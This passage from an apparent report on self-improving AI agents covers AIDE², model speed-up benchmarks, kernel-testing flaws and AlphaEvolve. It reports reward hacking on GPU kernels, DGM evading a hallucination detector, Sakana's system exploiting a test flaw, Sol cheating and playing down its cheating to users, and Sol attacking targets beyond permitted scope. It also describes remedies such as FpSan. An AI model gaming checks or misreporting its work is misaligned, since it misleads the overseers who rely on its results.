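| Benchmark | Starting agent | AIDE85 | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests), contest score | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions), average percentile as a fraction | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
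| FML-Bench (research code), average improvement | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting), gain in skill | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

AIDE85 improved on the simplified starting agent on all four benchmarks. Its advantage over the production agent is less consistent. The two are practically equal on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about the size of the statistical error. The advantage on WeatherBench is large but comes from three runs of a single task. AIDE85 was well ahead on ALE-Bench, but the production agent did no better than the starting agent. Two years of human work had apparently not helped with this kind of problem, so ALE-Bench is a weak test of whether the loop can outdo experts.

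The "eight days against two years" comparison is also misleading. The production agent, built over those two years, did the rewriting in the outer loop, so the eight-day run made use of the earlier human work.

Weco then looked for reward hacking in writing GPU kernels, a kind of task that the run had not included. Each agent could see how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had been more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half its speedup in the program. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent (21 of 38 cases) to 32% for AIDE85 (12 of 38). The production agent's rate was 39%.

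*AIDE²* (2026), a blog post by the software company Noqta about Weco's July announcement, reports a fall from 63% to 34%. The figures of 55% and 32% come from Weco's later, fuller paper. The fall is substantial in both sources, though the measure also counts kernels that an agent had tuned in good faith to the one input it could test.

Lower rates don't eliminate the problem. When researchers asked DGM to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it sometimes evaded the detector instead. AIDE85 contains a patch for a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own evaluator, the kind of access that EURISKO's heuristic exploited. Some of AIDE85's higher score in the selection tasks may also come from the repaired script.

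### Does a better agent cost less to run?

An agent can score higher on a benchmark while costing more per solved task. If an agent solves 20% of tasks at $1 per attempt, each solved task costs $5. If a new version solves 50% at $3 per attempt, each solved task costs $6. DGM's method of generating several solutions and comparing them would raise the cost per attempt, so we can't tell from its benchmark results alone whether it became more or less efficient.

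MGM's results leave the same uncertainty. On Polyglot, its small model with the new scaffold beat the published score of GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. A small model is usually cheaper per token, but the saving disappears if the scaffold makes it use many times more tokens.

SICA comes closer to optimising its own efficiency, because it compares versions using a score that improves with lower cost and shorter running time as well as with more solved tasks. But the rise from 17% to 53% is in the share of tasks solved, and a version can get a higher combined score without being cheaper.

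AIDE² provides the best evidence of an actual saving. The starting agent put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each new prompt, so its prompts grew throughout a run. AIDE85 includes only a short summary of the original program and recent attempts. If at least 15% of the attempts have had bugs, it also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times smaller than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench, more than 40 times smaller on WeatherBench 2, and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

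AIDE85 used the savings to search more within the same budget. This fits Omohundro's argument that an agent with a limited budget has a reason to avoid waste. The outer agent's task was to raise the score within a fixed budget, and it found without being told that shorter prompts would help. But people had told it to improve the agent, so it was not acting unasked.

Srikanth and colleagues don't report how much less AIDE85 would have to spend to match the starting agent's results, which would measure efficiency directly, but one comparison gives a rough idea. AIDE85 scored 1,790 on ALE-Bench with the inexpensive model Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $5 per run. The starting agent scored 1,796 with Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, and a limit of $20. The new scaffold and cheaper model together did about as well on a quarter of the budget.

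The saving didn't carry over to MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 scored about the same with either scaffold. Part of the advantage on ALE-Bench may come from avoiding runs that end early. In 48 of its 300 runs at the higher budget, the starting agent stopped early because its prompt had become too long for the model.

AIDE85's code is also complex, and Weco can't tell which parts matter. One rule is supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the test runs, the rule had never changed a choice. Parts that have no effect make the code harder for people to maintain and to fit into a product, and no benchmark measures this drawback.

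### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Weco has its own scale for recursive self-improvement. At Level 0, the loop works but is slower than people. At Level 1, a system improves itself more efficiently than people improve it by hand. At Level 2, "ignition", a newer version is also better at making improvements than its predecessor on the same budget. Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on a constant budget. The definitions of Levels 1 and 2 are as quoted by iCompaas, a software company's website, and those of Levels 0 and 3 are according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷.

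Weco claims that AIDE² reached Level 1, but does not claim Level 2. Even Level 1 is open to doubt, because the comparison with people relies on a production agent that also did the rewriting and had to work as a commercial product as well as score highly on research tasks.

The researchers used a swap test to test for Level 2. They ran six attempts, of 50 steps each, to improve AIDE47, the version accepted at step 47. AIDE47 did the rewriting in three runs, and the production agent did it in the other three. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 with AIDE47 and 0.782 with the production agent.

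AIDE47 came close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. If this difference is real, AIDE47 could find the same improvements for about half the cost, but not better ones. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. More runs would have been too expensive, since every step requires testing a new agent on the full set of tasks.

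DGM offers some positive evidence. It reached 50.0% on SWE-bench when each version edited itself, compared with 39.0% when the agent that did the editing stayed fixed. A likely explanation is that editing an agent is a coding task, so a version that codes better also makes better changes to its own code. But luck can strongly affect which versions a single run finds, and the comparison doesn't have an early and a late version improve the same agent.

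STOP gave the most direct measure of the ability to improve programs, because it scored each improver on how well it improved other programs. The gains with GPT-4 are therefore evidence that an improver can get better at improving, at least on small programming problems.

None of these experiments tested whether agents got better at saving resources. A coding agent that fixes more bugs may also become better at finding waste in its scaffold.

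### When the improvements run out

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* gives a simple argument that any loop of this kind must slow down if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. Let V₀ be the quality of the first version, B the highest quality that any reachable version could have, and ηₜ the gain in round t. The gains can't add up to more than the distance to the ceiling:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

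Because a score cannot exceed 100%, an agent that solves 60% of tasks can gain five percentage points at most eight times. If it keeps rewriting its code, its gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

The paper focuses on what could raise B. If an agent can edit only its prompt, the best prompt might let it solve 70% of tasks. If it can also write new tools, the ceiling might rise to 85%. A change to the scaffold can also make further changes possible. For example, an agent can write a script that runs tests in isolation and later use it to check repairs it couldn't check before. So the gains could grow again for a time, even though the weights stay the same.

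If each set of weights has a maximum quality, as the paper assumes, an agent that rewrites only its scaffold must level off eventually, and improving further would require new weights or a different model architecture. The argument would fail if quality had no maximum, as might be true of an open-ended goal such as making scientific discoveries. A growing set of possible changes doesn't guarantee continued progress, because each new change might help less than the one before.

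If the system simply picks the best answer, running more agents lets it reach the level of the best agent sooner, but not exceed it. Letting the agents vote could do better, provided that fewer than half of them fail on any given task. In the paper's test, 30 agents using models from one family attempted 55 software repairs, and a majority of the agents failed on 23.

The available data fit the argument but don't prove it. In that test, each further round of revision helped less, but the remaining tasks were also harder. In 401 software development sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next, but 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern. The paper proposes a better experiment that would keep the model fixed, add new abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure whether the gains increase again.

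AIDE² may have been levelling off. It accepted five of its seven rewrites in the first half of the run. The original run ended at 0.778, close to the average of 0.780 and 0.782 in the later tests that started from AIDE47. The similar results would be expected if all of these runs were approaching the same ceiling, but they could also reflect the limited number of steps.

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold can reduce the cost of a task only to the lowest level that any scaffold could achieve. Whether successive gains appear to shrink depends on the measure. Cutting the cost from $0.10 to $0.05 saves five cents per task, and halving it again saves only two and a half cents, but each halving doubles the number of tasks that $100 will pay for, from 1,000 to 2,000 and then to 4,000. If no scaffold could bring the cost below $0.02, $100 would pay for at most 5,000 tasks, five times the original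 number. Cheaper serving or new model weights could lower that minimum cost, but none of these agents could change either.

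## Does skill at speeding up AI code rise with general capability?

The experiments with self-editing agents used too few models to show much about whether more capable models are better at saving resources. A more direct test is to ask successive models to speed up the same slow program and compare the results. Stronger models usually do better, often by a wide margin. However, two models with almost the same general score can differ greatly in this skill, and some reported speed-ups have turned out to be false.

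### One task for every Claude model

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

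If the original program took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the researcher's 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's about 70 seconds.

These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from production code, so a 52-fold speed-up may not be possible there. The comparison with a person is also limited, because a researcher with a month might do far better than one with a day. But every Claude model starts from the same code, so the comparison between models is fair, provided that the newer ones haven't just become better at getting invalid speed-ups past the checks.

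The speedup multiples can also make the later progress look more valuable than it is. Opus 4 had already cut the original running time by about 67%, and Mythos Preview cut it by about 98%. Mythos Preview's version saves someone who runs the program once only a further 31% of the original running time, but it allows a laboratory with a fixed stock of GPUs and many experiments to do about 17 times as many runs than Opus 4's would.

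General ability rose over roughly the same period. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. METR could establish only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

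This is weak evidence that general ability produced the faster code, because much else about the models probably changed during that year, including how much their developers trained them on programming. Comparing several models that one company tested at the same time is more informative.

### Four models on the same tests

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, allows such a comparison. It covers Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, the mid-priced Terra, the cheap Luna, and the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published the same day, describes the four tests of AI research for which the announcement gives separate scores:

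- Research debugging asks a model to find and fix 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments. Each had taken experienced researchers hours or days.
- KernelGen 1P asks it to write correct GPU kernels for OpenAI's own hardware and make them faster than a baseline.
- NanoGPT gives it one GPU and asks it to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a target quality.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it one GPU and five hours to improve a small open model through further training.

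Only KernelGen and NanoGPT measure efficiency directly. The table also lists each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad test of reasoning, coding and other work, as a rough measure of general capability.

| Test | Sol | Terra | GPT-5.5 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (general) | 58.9 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
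| KernelGen 1P | 61.1% | 49.2% | 29.3% | 22.4% |
| NanoGPT | 9.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 38.8% | 29.6% |
| OpenAI's combined index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.7% | 41.9% |

The models' general ranking predicts their rankings on the speed-up tests fairly well. On KernelGen the four models finish in the same order, and on each of the other tests only one adjacent pair swaps. For example, Terra beats Sol at speeding up training, although Sol has the higher general score. The tendency is fairly clear, but four models are too few to measure the correlation precisely.

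OpenAI calls the combined figure its RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index and emphasises that Sol scores 16.2 points more than GPT-5.5. It hasn't published the weights behind the index, which is not a simple average of the four scores (for Sol, that would be 47.3%). Luna also scores slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the index, despite scoring lower on three of the four tests. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the index. None of the tests measures whether a model that has improved a system then becomes better at improving it again, although the index's name suggests that they do.

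The NanoGPT scores look low because of how OpenAI calculates them. If t₀ is the original training time and t₁ is the time after the model's changes, the score is

(t₀ − t₁) / t₀,

with a minimum of 0. Sol's 9.7% therefore corresponds to a program about 1.11 times as fast as the original, and Terra's 14.5% to one about 1.17 times as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times as fast.

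On Anthropic's task the best model far outperformed a skilled researcher, while on a similar task at OpenAI the best of these models was far behind the best human solution. The starting code probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic also compared its models with what one researcher could do in a day, while OpenAI used the best solution anyone had found. OpenAI counts a failed attempt as zero, so if its scores are averages, some attempts may have scored much higher. Either result alone would give a forecaster a very misleading idea of how models compare with people.

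### The newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the tests with the company's next flagship. Astra beat Sol on NanoGPT and scored 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 faults, compared with 28 for Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra performed strongly on kernels.

Whether Astra's gains match its gain in general capability depends on the general test used. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with 83.0% for Sol, and 64.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks, compared with 22.4% for Sol. But on a slightly later version of the Intelligence Index, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. A model can apparently improve a great deal at difficult technical work while its score on a broad average barely changes.

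The GPT-6 generation also includes a new Sol model, which scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on KernelGen, slightly lower on research debugging, and about the same on tests of hacking skill. A higher version number therefore does not guarantee that a model is better at optimisation, or even more capable in general.

### The Luna case and OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI also announced in July 2026 that Sol had carried out Luna's post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its initial training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher used a short prompt to tell Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, start the training and check that everything was running.

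OpenAI employee Jason Liu later clarified that most of the settings already existed, because OpenAI had used them for Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted them to the smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that this work would otherwise have taken two senior researchers perhaps two more weeks.

That is a useful saving of about four weeks of one person's labour, but it shows little about Sol's ability to save computing power. OpenAI charges 80% less for Luna than for Sol, presumably because Luna is a smaller model, and Luna's size was settled before Sol started work. Sol also had a procedure that people had already tested on a larger model, so the case is better evidence that Sol can run a complicated job than that it can devise a better procedure.

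OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI cautions that NanoGPT involves only a small training setup and doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a leading system. On PostTrainBench Lite, the models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. METR also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI also placed Astra below the High threshold, and Astra's debugging score was still below the level OpenAI associates with High.

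These judgements come from the company that sells the models, and it has reasons to lean either way. A High rating would require it to add safeguards, while strong self-improvement scores help advertise a product. But the judgements fit the test results. A model can be very good at speeding up a given program without being able to do the rest of a research engineer's job.

### How much comes from targeted training?

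A laboratory can also train a model to speed up AI code. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 specifically to write and improve kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages for GPUs. Kernels suit such training because a computer can check their output and measure their speed automatically. If the higher scores come from this training, they are not a by-product of general capability.

Terra and GPT-5.5 have almost the same general score, 55.0 and 54.8, and similar scores on a separate index of coding agents, 77.4 and 76.4. Yet in OpenAI's table, Terra scored 49.2% on KernelGen while GPT-5.5 scored 29.3%, and Terra's NanoGPT score was more than five times GPT-5.5's. Neither general ability nor ordinary coding skill seems to account for gaps that large. Targeted training is the most likely explanation, though the two models may differ in other ways that the indexes don't measure.

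Sol is a stronger model than Luna, but the two probably had similar practice with kernels, because they belong to the same generation and most of Luna's post-training settings came from Sol's. Sol scored 61.1% on KernelGen, while Luna scored only 22.4%, less than the older GPT-5.5.

On these figures, targeted training can add a good deal of optimisation skill at a given level of general capability, but a weak model gains much less from it. This supports the claim that optimisation skill tends to rise with capability. Part of the rise depends on developers choosing to train for it, though, so the figures don't support a forecast that the skill will arrive by itself. Most large developers probably will train for it, since serving models costs them a great deal of money.

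Kevin-32B, a small specialist model from 2025, is another example. The company Cognition and researchers at Stanford University trained the model, which has 32 billion weights, to write kernels by rewarding it for correct and fast code. On a set of test problems, the average speed of its kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged only 0.78, though it is better than Kevin-32B at most other tasks, so Kevin-32B's skill at writing kernels didn't come from greater general capability.

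### Kernel and whole-program benchmarks

Kevin-32B's test problems came from KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in February 2025. It contains 250 pieces of neural-network code written in PyTorch, which a model has to replace with faster kernels. The model succeeds on a problem only if its kernel is both correct and faster than the original. At the time, the best reasoning models succeeded on fewer than 20% of the problems.

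METR soon obtained better results on a version of KernelBench from which it had removed flawed problems. It put models in a simple agent that could test a kernel, see what had gone wrong and try again. The average speed-up, counting the best result for each problem, was about 1.8 times. The two studies measured different things on different sets of problems, so their results aren't directly comparable. But METR's results suggest that a single attempt without testing greatly understates what a model can do. When two models have had different scaffolds or budgets, a difference in their speed-ups may have little to do with the models themselves.

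Making a whole program faster is harder than rewriting one known piece of it, because the agent must first find out where the time goes. The benchmark GSO, also from 2025, contains 102 such tasks from ten real software projects. To succeed, an agent must achieve about the same speed-up as the project's developers did. The first agents tested succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks, while leading agents at the time could repair well over half of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Both benchmarks use real code and let the agent run it, so the difference in scores reflects a large gap between general programming ability and skill at optimisation.

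SWE-fficiency, released in late 2025, found a similar gap on 498 tasks. On average, agents achieved less than 15% of the speed-up that human experts did. It also found that agents had trouble locating the slow part of a program, following how its functions worked together, and keeping it correct after a change.

These results predate the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do much better. They are still useful because they show which part of the work lagged. An agent that can speed up a kernel when someone points to it may be unable to tell which of ten thousand functions is worth speeding up. It would need both skills to save resources without being asked.

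### How a slow or broken kernel can look fast

The speed-ups reported in these tests are useful only if the faster code still does the same work, which is surprisingly easy to get wrong with kernels.

One problem is that the timer can stop too early. A computer's main processor sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. If sending the work takes 10 microseconds and the calculation takes 10 milliseconds, a timer that stops once the work is sent makes the kernel look a thousand times faster than it is. A careful test waits for the GPU to finish, but the measurement can still be wrong if the kernel puts the work in a separate queue that the timer doesn't cover.

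Wrong answers can also pass a test. Suppose a kernel should calculate the average of a million numbers, and the test supplies random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct answer will almost always be within 0.001 of 0.5. If the test accepts an error of 0.01, a kernel that always returns 0.5 without reading the numbers will pass and run extremely fast.

The best-known failure involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. (CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs.) Sakana claimed that the system produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside users reran some of the kernels within days and found much smaller gains or none. One user found that a kernel was about three times slower than the original.

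Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the test program. The test calculated the correct answer first and left it in the GPU's memory. A kernel that allocated memory for its own answer could be given the same block, with the correct answer still in it, and pass after doing little or none of the calculation. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the system generated many kernels and kept those that scored well, whether they used a better algorithm or exploited a flaw in the test. The company revised its claims, and its researchers later built a stricter benchmark.

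Kernels that fail in less obvious ways remain common, as Weco found when it tested its research agents.

### Do more capable models cheat less?

False speed-ups might become less of a problem as capability rises if stronger models were also more honest, but the evidence for this is mixed so far. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected an unusually high rate of cheating, such as exploiting faults in the test environment, so it did not consider its estimate of the model's abilities reliable. OpenAI thinks the cause may be training that made Sol more persistent, since a model that keeps trying after honest methods fail is more likely to try dishonest ones.

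The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. One model, Sol, described some of its strategies as cheating in its written reasoning, but often played them down or left them out in its messages to the user. An engineer who asked such a model whether its speed-up was genuine could therefore get a false answer.

Astra did better on a related test, in which OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking exercises and checked whether they attacked anything outside the permitted target. OpenAI reports that, without its product safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This suggests that cheating depends on how a developer trains a model and does not automatically rise with capability. But hacking exercises are not optimisation tasks, and OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so for now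 it is safer to rely on tests than on a model's good behaviour.

### Tests that catch false speed-ups

Some of the remedies are simple. A test can use inputs of different sizes and values that the agent hasn't seen, so a kernel that always returns 0.5 will fail. It can fill the GPU's memory with invalid values before each run, so the kernel can't reuse a correct answer left there earlier. It can wait for all of the GPU's queues to finish before stopping the clock. KernelGen forbids moving the work to the main processor or interfering with the measurement. Engineers can also put the kernel into the program that will use it and time the whole program. If the original kernel took 10% of the running time, one that is ten times as fast can save only 9% of the total.

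Checking the numbers themselves is harder, because a correct kernel may not return exactly the same numbers as the original. Computers store most fractions and large numbers approximately, and the order of operations affects the rounding. If you start with 100,000,000 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding drops the 1, but subtracting first gives 1. Fast kernels often change the order of additions, so tests have to accept small differences. A tolerance wide enough for every correct kernel may also let through some that are wrong. Faulty versions of softmax, a common operation in language models, have passed KernelBench in this way.

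OpenAI has invested in an open-source tool that avoids this problem for many kernels. Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*, the tool's documentation, explains how it works:

1. FpSan converts each number that a kernel uses into an integer with the same number of bits, w. Zero becomes 0 and one becomes 1.
2. It replaces the kernel's arithmetic with arithmetic on these integers, which wraps around after 2ʷ values, much as a clock wraps around after 12 hours.
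3. An engineer runs the fast kernel and a simple reference kernel on the same inputs, both under FpSan, and checks that the results are identical.

Integer arithmetic of this kind has no rounding, so the order of additions makes no difference. With 8 bits, the integers wrap around after 256 values, so adding 200, 100 and 50 gives 94 in any order, because 350 − 256 = 94. A kernel that accidentally left out the 50 would give 44. The engineer doesn't need to choose a tolerance, because any difference between the two kernels' outputs means they don't do the same calculation.

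FpSan also preserves some rules for exponentials, which language models use to relate one token to another. *Schanuel's conjecture and the semantics of FPSan*, a blog post by one of the tool's authors, proves a guarantee assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved but widely believed statement in number theory. FpSan will always give the same result for two mathematically equivalent kernels if they use only addition, subtraction, multiplication, exponentials and the constants −1, 0 and 1, and if the steps they take don't depend on the numbers they receive. These conditions cover matrix multiplication and most of the work of relating tokens.

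FpSan is guaranteed not to reject a correct kernel of this type. It may pass a wrong one, although a mistake usually changes the result. FpSan also ignores rounding, so it can't detect a kernel that does the right calculation too imprecisely to be useful. For example, it treats a conversion between two common 16-bit formats as harmless even when the conversion loses precision. Triton recommends ordinary numerical tests for such problems and warns that FpSan doesn't replace checking whether parts of a kernel interfere with each other when they run at the same time.

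An engineer therefore needs FpSan to check the structure of the calculation, numerical tests to check its accuracy, and careful timing to measure its speed. Researchers are also developing tools that prove two GPU programs equivalent. Such proofs are possible for many kernels, even though Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program.

Better checks also make it easier to train models to write kernels, because the reward depends on the test. If a laboratory trains a model against a test that accepts answers left over in memory, the model will learn to look for them. So some of the rise in optimisation skill may come from better evaluators, not only from more capable models. People have built most of those evaluators so far, and a system that set out to make itself more efficient without being asked would have to find a suitable one or build its own.

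## What have models gained when put to work on the systems that run them?

Since at least 2024, AI companies have used their models to improve the scheduling rules, kernels and chips that AI systems run on. Google and OpenAI have put the results into production. Reported savings range from 0.7% of Google's computing resources to 20% of the cost of serving one OpenAI model. People chose what to improve each time, so these cases mainly show what models can do when told what to improve.

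### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves a program through repeated trials. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
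3. A Gemini model proposes edits. The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The engineer's function scores the new version. It can start with small, easy tests, so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. The new version joins the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The engineer therefore decides what counts as an improvement, and AlphaEvolve searches for one. Google has used it on several of its own systems, including these three:

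| System | What AlphaEvolve changed | How Google checked the change | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in data centres | The rule for ranking machines | Simulations with workloads AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, then measurements after the rollout | 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | The rule for dividing large matrices into smaller blocks | Running time on real chips, including for matrix shapes AlphaEvolve hadn't seen | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
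| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU | The circuit description, from which it removed unnecessary bits | Verification of the circuit's behaviour and review by chip designers | No figure |

The Borg result is the best documented. Machines waste resources when they run out of memory but still have idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve's rule uses two numbers for each machine: c, the share of its free processor capacity that a job would take, and m, the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

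−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg generally assigns jobs to machines with higher scores. Suppose a job would take half the free processor capacity and half the free memory on machine A, for a score of −3. On machine B, it would take half the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory, for a score of −5.8. The rule favours A because a second such job on B would use up the processors and leave 80% of the free memory idle.

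A bad rule could have wasted resources, but it couldn't have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg excludes those machines first. By May 2025 the new rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It therefore predates the Gemini 2.0 models, so a weaker model presumably found it.

The circuit is the weakest of the three examples. Google's chip-design software independently found the same unnecessary bits at a later stage, so Google would probably have made the saving anyway. Google DeepMind also reports making one version of FlashAttention, a kernel that relates tokens to one another, up to 32.5% faster. It says this enables future savings but gives no figure for savings in production.

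None of these changes made the running copy of Gemini cheaper in the way that a shorter prompt would. The faster training kernel benefits later Gemini models, and Borg handles many kinds of job besides AI. But the changes did reduce Google's costs, and the kernel work took days instead of the weeks or months that engineers would have needed. (Google DeepMind's announcement gives weeks, while Novikov and colleagues give several months.)

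Stronger models made AlphaEvolve more effective, but larger models did not improve its predecessor, FunSearch, which changed one short function at a time. A more capable model may therefore find no more savings than a weaker one if its scaffold is too restrictive.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May of that year, describes the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, where similar work had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database, it cut the amount of data written to storage per request by 20%. The update gives no total for the savings in running Gemini.

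### Amdahl's law

The Gemini kernel became 23% faster, but training became only 1% shorter. The computer architect Gene Amdahl explained in the 1960s why speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a part takes a fraction f of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The fraction of time saved is f × (1 − 1/s).

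If "23% faster" means that the kernel's time fell to 1/1.23 of what it was, the kernel now takes about 19% less time. A 1% saving overall then implies that

f = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 0.053.

The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. The estimate is rough because Google may have rounded the 1%. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between about 3% and 8%.

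*KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's kernel-writing agent produced kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours. Again, the whole program's running time falls by a smaller proportion than the kernel's.

A forecaster should therefore look for savings across the whole system. Cutting total cost by 20% is much harder than cutting the cost of one kernel by 20%. If kernels accounted for 80% of the cost of serving a model, together they would have to run a third faster to reduce the total by 20%.

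### GPT-5.5 and the division of work on a GPU

OpenAI's first detailed example concerns GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. More capable models are often slower, but OpenAI wanted to serve GPT-5.5 as quickly per token as GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Codex, the company's coding agent, helped it reach that target.

The clearest improvement was in how a GPU divides requests among its computing cores. OpenAI had split each request into a fixed number of pieces, which works badly when requests vary in size. With eight pieces per request, a very long request can occupy eight cores while the others sit idle, and a very short one becomes pieces too small to be worth separating.

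Codex analysed several weeks of production traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work. OpenAI says the rules increased token-generation speed by more than 20%. If every GPU produced 20% more tokens in the same time, the hardware cost per generated token would fall by about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). But OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured speed, so the figure could refer to either each GPU's total output or how fast a user receives an answer.

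Despite this saving, OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. It argued that the new model would need fewer tokens for the same work.

Codex also helped OpenAI's engineers identify which optimisations deserved more work. This required some judgement about where the savings were, but the engineers had already set the goal of faster serving.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its own serving software

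The closest case so far to a model optimising itself is GPT-5.6 Sol. In its July 2026 account of the model's efficiency, OpenAI describes four kinds of work:

- Sol analysed production traffic, looked for machines with too much or too little to do, and tested new ways to route requests.
- It looked for calculations that the serving software could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and rewrote production kernels.
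- It ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model for speculative decoding. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable.
- It tested settings for different workloads, including how many requests to process together, how to divide the model among chips and how to manage the key-value cache.

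OpenAI reports that the kernel work reduced the total cost of serving by 20% and that the better draft model increased token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. It gives no figure for load balancing or the settings, though it describes the saving from load balancing as dramatic.

A draft model is a particularly good target for this kind of work because a worse one makes answers slower but no less accurate, so Sol could judge most changes by speed alone.

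A simple calculation shows how much difference a draft model can make. Suppose it proposes k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, as long as it has accepted all the earlier ones. If the large model accepts all k, it adds one more token of its own. The average number of tokens per pass is then

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

With four proposed tokens and a 70% chance of acceptance, each pass produces about 2.77 tokens. Raising the chance to 78% increases this to 3.23, or 17% more, if the new draft model is no slower. So a gain of more than 15% doesn't require a radically better draft model. Under the break-even formula for searches, such a gain could still pay for hundreds of experiments when OpenAI applies it to the requests of a billion users.

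Kernels need more careful checking, because a faulty one can change the model's answers. OpenAI used FpSan, among other tools, to help verify Sol's kernels. OpenAI also describes a general process of measuring production, finding the largest inefficiencies, making changes and confirming that the whole system has improved.

The settings are a different kind of problem because there are so many combinations. Five settings with ten possible values each would give 100,000 combinations for every kind of workload. OpenAI's engineers had relied on broad rules because they couldn't search that many options systematically. Sol's advantage may have come as much from searching many combinations quickly as from insight.

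OpenAI also credits Sol with finding sources of imbalance that people had overlooked. This is better evidence that a model can notice waste than a kernel rewrite, where someone has already pointed it to the code. But Sol was analysing the traffic to make serving more efficient, so this result doesn't show that it would have noticed the imbalance while doing something else.

### How autonomous was Sol?

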